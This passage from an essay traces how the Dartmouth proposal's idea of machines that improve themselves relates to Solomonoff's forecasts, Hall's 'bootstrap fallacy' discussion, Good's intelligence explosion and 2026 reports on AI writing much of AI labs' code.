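His likelier dates would have put a self-improving machine between 1992 and 2020 if milestone C had followed B as quickly as he thought possible. He knew of two attempts that had fallen short. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get the General Problem Solver, their early program for handling many kinds of problem, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had succeeded in several areas, but Lenat could not get it to devise good heuristics, or rules of thumb, for itself.

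Solomonoff did not expect runaway growth to start at milestone C. In his forecast it comes after F, more than a decade later, when artificial computer scientists are as numerous as human ones. They help to make computers cheaper, and cheaper computers pay for more artificial computer scientists. He wrote this as two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the whole computer science community, human and artificial, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on artificial scientists, and A is set to 0.1733 so that x would double every four years if c stayed at 1, and every two years if c stayed at 2. Together the equations give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R, and c reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive R.

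In a simpler case, the first doubling takes four years, the second two, the third one, and so on. The total time approaches eight years but never passes it, however many doublings there are.

If annual spending (R) is cut by a factor of 100, c takes only about five times as long to become infinite. With R = 1, enough to buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price, it takes between four and five years. With R = 0.1 it takes about 11 years, and with R = 0.01 a little over 21. Solomonoff's own figures suggested R = 0.1. He guessed that hardware to match one brain cost $10 million in 1985, so hardware to match 10,000 brains cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to $100 million, and a budget of $10 million a year would then buy the equivalent of a tenth of the community annually.

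He did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations have stopped applying, and that these equations needed computing costs to keep falling exponentially, which had so far required a series of radically new technologies. He still thought the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. Like Good's argument, the equations leave out the possibility that improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

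The essay puts Dartmouth and self-improving machines on one timeline, but Solomonoff did not present Dartmouth as a prediction of those machines. He chose 1956 as a starting point because people came to the workshop from all over to discuss their work, and research sped up afterward.

### Hall and the bootstrap fallacy

Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007) grew out of a talk he gave at AI@50, the conference for the workshop's fiftieth anniversary. He kept the word "Probably" when he quoted item 5, and he correctly introduced it as one of seven aspects of the problem to be studied. He did not present it as a prediction of an intelligence explosion. He quoted it to show that AI researchers had pursued, without success, Turing's idea of a machine that learns its way to adult intelligence.

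McCarthy's advice taker led to important work on logic and planning but never showed the general learning ability that had motivated it. Later researchers built a series of general architectures for thinking, from the General Problem Solver to SOAR. According to Hall, the systems that learned from experience could do so only within an area fixed in advance, and the general ones gained new abilities only when somebody programmed them. Research on programs that write programs flourished until about 1980 and then faded.

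Two of Lenat's programs came closest. AM started with simple mathematical concepts and used heuristics to look for interesting new ones. Eurisko also used heuristics to look for better heuristics, so it was an attempt at self-improvement. Both seemed to work well and then, in Hall's phrase, "ran out of steam". Lenat and John Seely Brown gave an explanation in 1983. AM stored its concepts as short pieces of code, and a small change to a short piece of mathematical code often produces another sensible concept. As the code grew longer, random changes became less likely to produce anything useful.

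Experiences like these gave rise to the label "bootstrap fallacy" for the view that it is a mistake to expect a machine to improve itself without limit. Hall accepted that this view was right about many particular machines, but he wanted to know whether it applied to all possible ones.

The record Hall assembled counts against a much stronger claim than item 5 makes. The Dartmouth proposal said that an intelligent machine would probably improve itself, and a program that improves for a while and then stalls does not contradict that. Hall also left out Samuel's checkers program, which learned to beat its author. On the modest reading of item 5, in which self-improvement means learning from experience, the half-century after Dartmouth included successes as well as failures.

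To answer his own question, Hall defined "universality" as a level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. He distinguished this from human-level intelligence, since a human-level machine might be able to build its equal but nothing better. He also distinguished it from speed. If computers kept improving at their usual rate, a human-level program would run 1,000 times faster after ten years and could produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks, but it might still be unable to learn anything a person couldn't.

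Besides the record of failures, he considered two arguments against universality:

- Every known learner has a ceiling. Chimpanzees will never build a chimp-level AI, however long they work at it, and people don't experience runaway self-improvement either.
- A learner has to favor some guesses over others, which researchers call its inductive bias. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, and a weak one makes it too slow for hard problems. So any learner that works in practice must have a limited range.

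On the other side, he pointed out that evolution also searches and builds on what it finds. If the reasoning behind the bootstrap fallacy were right, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. He also cited Solomonoff's later theory of prediction, which can in principle find any regularity in a string of symbols. No computer can carry out the method exactly, but nothing seems to prevent better and better approximations.

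Hall found an argument about science most compelling. An individual scientist has limited memory, grows old and dies, and can get stuck in a mistaken way of thinking. The scientific community can replace its members and its theories, and there appears to be no upper bound on what it can eventually learn. This also answers the point about bias, because different scientists start with different biases and the community can find out which ones work. Hall argued that if people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a machine that emulates the whole community. He concluded that "the universality hypothesis is true".

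That is too strong, because the absence of a visible limit after a few centuries of science doesn't show that there isn't one. Science has also grown partly by adding people, money and instruments, so its exponential progress is not clear evidence that a fixed group can get better at improving itself. But the example does show that a community can go on learning long after any one member would have stalled, which weakens the inference from AM and Eurisko to all possible machines.

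Hall believed that improvement could be unlimited, but he did not expect a sudden explosion. He was replying to the writer Vernor Vinge and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worried that a machine might improve itself too fast for people to control. Hall thought that only about ten supercomputers in the world could run a human-level AI, and that each, working full time, would roughly match one normal person. He expected that turning a theory of mind into working software would take years and that the first versions would be full of bugs. Above all, he thought there would have to be a community of machines at the level of research scientists before each improvement could lead to more without limit.

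One of his reasons is much weaker now. He considered automatic programming among the least developed parts of AI and predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but programming has since become one of the things AI does best. His claim that a community of machine researchers is required has held up better. It resembles Solomonoff's milestone F, where growth also depends on many artificial scientists working together.

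### Histories that start with Good or Turing

Hall discussed runaway self-improvement at length without mentioning Good, while other writers have cited Good but not the proposal. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, began *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* by calling self-improving software a dream as old as computer science. He could have cited item 5 for this, but he quoted Turing's passage on the child machine, followed by Good, Minsky and von Neumann.

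None of Yampolskiy's 118 references is to the proposal, although one is to Hall's paper, which reproduces item 5 in full. He cited Hall for the view that researchers had fallen for the bootstrap fallacy, without adding that Hall had argued against that view. He also remarked that Good, Minsky and von Neumann had all published on the idea in 1966. The shared date is misleading, since Good had described the intelligence explosion in 1958 and von Neumann had died in 1957. Yampolskiy mentions Minsky, who co-wrote the proposal, only for what he published 11 years later.

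Yampolskiy's idea was more demanding than item 5, because he counted self-improvement as recursive only if the gains grew over time. He thought the ordinary kind soon ran into diminishing returns. His example was a program that makes other programs faster and then works on its own code. It might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. Item 5 would cover both that program and one that never stopped improving.

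Good's vocabulary has also prevailed. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion* and Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?*, both from 2012, take their titles from his term. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) dates the hypothesis of runaway machine intelligence to Good's 1965 paper and credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with defining recursive self-improvement in the 2000s. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) discusses Good and then Vinge.

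Some recent accounts make Good's idea sound closer to item 5 than it was. Scientific American describes it as a system intelligent enough "to rewrite itself", but his argument was mainly about machines designing other machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more careful and notes that the feedback he described need not involve a program that rewrites its own code.

It makes sense to start a history of the intelligence explosion with Good, because the Dartmouth proposal doesn't describe one. There is a stronger case for including item 5 in a history of self-improvement as a research goal. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* calls self-improvement "a foundational objective of artificial intelligence" and traces it through Turing, von Neumann and Eurisko. The proposal is good evidence that the objective was foundational, since it put self-improvement on the field's first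 list of problems.

No known text from 2025 or 2026 quotes item 5, or the phrase "improve themselves", in a discussion of self-improving AI, though some may well exist. Writing for the workshop's seventieth anniversary covers the subject only briefly. WE's *Ten Men, One Summer* (2026), an unsigned online essay, lists self-improvement among the seven problems. It omits the "probably", but presents self-improvement as a research topic rather than a prophecy. *Seventy years of AI* (Lin, Hua and colleagues, 2026) sums up Dartmouth in its abstract as a bold hypothesis about simulating intelligence, which reflects the founding conjecture rather than item 5.

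### Self-improvement in practice in 2026

AI now does much of the work of building AI, though people still direct and check it. Der Spiegel (2026) reported in the summer that AI wrote more than 80% of the code for Anthropic's AI systems. By September the company's model Claude was writing over 90% of its code, according to an October report by Infobae on a securities filing. These figures are relevant to self-improvement in the sense of a machine revising its own program, and to McCarthy's interest in programs that write programs. They don't show how much better the resulting models are, or how much of the improvement is due to Claude.

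In a measure closer to research, Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, reported that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development. "Leading" meant that it could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. That seems enough for Solomonoff's milestone C, which required only a machine that could usefully work on improving itself. It does not show recursive self-improvement because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, AI can take on a growing share of the work without each improvement adding to the capacity for the next.

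A researcher named Yang, who was about to join OpenAI, told Der Spiegel that self-improvement still depended on people to choose which part of the code to improve and to judge the results. Judging the results may be the harder task to hand over. According to *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), if the same family of models proposes a change and grades it, a higher score may mean only that the models agree with themselves more.

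Some experimental systems do improve themselves more literally. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code and takes coding tests to see whether the changes helped. Since editing its own code is a coding task, an agent that gets better at the tests should also get better at improving itself. Its scores rose during the experiment but stayed below those of the best commercial systems. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) relays the criticism that, in current self-improving systems, people fix the improvement procedure in advance and only the thing being improved changes. Shannon's sketch of a self-improving chess program had the same limitation. A few newer designs also revise the tests as the agent improves.

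Google DeepMind's statements concern the speed of progress, which Good's argument depends on but item 5 doesn't mention. In October 2026, according to Decrypt, the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. The two statements can both be true if AI's help has so far kept progress steady while further gains became harder to find. Such progress would fit item 5, but Good expected progress to accelerate.
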